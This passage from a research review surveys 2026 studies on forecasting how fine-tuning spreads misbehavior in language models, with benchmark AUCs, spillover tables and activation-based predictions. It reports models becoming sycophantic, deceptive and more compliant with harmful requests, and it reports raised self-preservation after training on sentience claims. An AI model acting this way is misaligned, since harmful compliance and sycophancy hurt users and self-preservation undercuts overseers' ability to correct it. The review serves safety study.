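In 2026, several groups tested forecasts directly. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as sycophancy and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset will significantly increase one kind of misbehavior, and by more than harmless fine-tuning does. In the test questions, both the model and the dataset were new to the forecaster, and about 22% of the answers were yes.

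Leading language models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability did little better than chance, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65 (guessing would give 0.5). On a version of the test with equal numbers of both answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Models that forecast their own behavior had an AUC of 0.45.

Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the problem into four measurements:

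- how often this kind of misbehavior had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how coherently the data pushes a model toward it, as rated by a language model that searches the dataset;
- how strongly the data pushes toward misbehavior of any kind;
- how often the target model already misbehaves in this way.

A logistic regression, fitted to the results of weaker models, combines these into a probability. Its AUC was 0.80, and it was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. Its mean squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting 22%.

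The forecaster has real skill, but most of it comes from the third measurement, the dataset's general tendency to cause misbehavior. It can predict that bad data in one area will often cause problems in others, which is the main lesson of emergent misalignment, but it is less informative about which problems. The outcomes it predicts are also answers to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the resulting models usually did better on such questions, but it was unclear whether they did better in open-ended conversations.

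Hunter and colleagues chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and self-preservation, and fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time. They then measured the spillover, meaning the change in each of the other traits, and compared several ways to predict it.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with the spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning of other models | 0.71 |
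| A prompt that asks the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgment | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| The model's own judgment | about 0.24 |

The best forecasts came from running the experiment on another model, which requires someone to train on the data first. A prompt takes much less compute and does almost as well. The forecast in the third row ignores which trait the researchers trained, yet it beats every forecast by Claude. Much of the spillover these studies measure is therefore a general drift that follows from almost any fine-tuning. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was back toward the version from before it was trained to be an assistant.

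Some of the specific effects would be hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, although Hunter and colleagues had predicted the opposite based on human psychology. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its self-preservation more than training it on any other harmless trait did. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller effects may be due to the random seed.

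Other groups predict how far a known behavior will spread. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines that predict a behavior's rate on other subjects from its rate on the training subject. They fitted these lines to all but one model and used them to predict the remaining one. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a slope of 0.16 from sports to medical advice, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Engineers also need the new model's rate on the training subject, which they can measure only after fine-tuning. The method can therefore save them from testing every other subject, but it can't help them decide beforehand whether to fine-tune.

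*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting the effects of fine-tuning without doing any. The method averages the model's internal representations of the training examples, then adds this average to the original model's activations while it answers test questions. In one task, where the training data carried a hidden preference for pandas, the method predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would favor pandas 23.2% of the time. After fine-tuning, the actual rate was 63.4%. The prediction was much too low, but it got the direction right. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings missed the effect completely. For a smaller model, the method took less than a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

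### Explanation or redescription

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) defends the more optimistic view. It argues that researchers should treat these cases as ordinary generalization from data, instead of collecting surprising behaviors or explaining them by analogy with people. It uses the similarity of representations to assess whether the generalization is "emergent" relative to the model before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this view: a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterward.

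The cheese experiment also supports this view, and more strongly than a correlation could. The researchers changed what the models learned before fine-tuning, kept the fine-tuning data the same, and got different generalizations that matched the change. The difference must therefore have come from an inductive bias the models already had.

But it is easy to name a bias after seeing the result. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy spread to new subjects at nearly the full rate whichever layers they trained, while unsafe advice did not. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily, which restates the result. Saying that "the agent learned the simpler goal" or "the broad solution is easier" also restates the result unless someone measures simplicity or ease separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the existing accounts of emergent misalignment make competing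 predictions, but nobody can yet test them against one another because each rests on its own combination of models, data and training.

Hunter and colleagues came closest to such a test. They gave Claude eight different theories to base its forecasts on, including one that training settles on the simplest feature that fits the data. None clearly improved on Claude's forecasts without a theory. This is evidence that the simplicity theory doesn't help a forecaster who has only the data and a verbal description of the theory. It is weaker evidence against simplicity as a cause of how models generalize, because Claude could not measure which features were simple for those models.

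Lovering and colleagues made that kind of measurement for grammatical rules by comparing the features' description lengths. Researchers could similarly measure how easily a model learns to separate bad advice from good advice in general, and how easily it learns to separate bad medical advice from everything else. If the ratio of these two measurements predicted how far misalignment spreads in models and datasets chosen beforehand, the efficiency account could be used to forecast generalization. Without such a measurement, the account explains why broad generalization is possible but not when to expect it.
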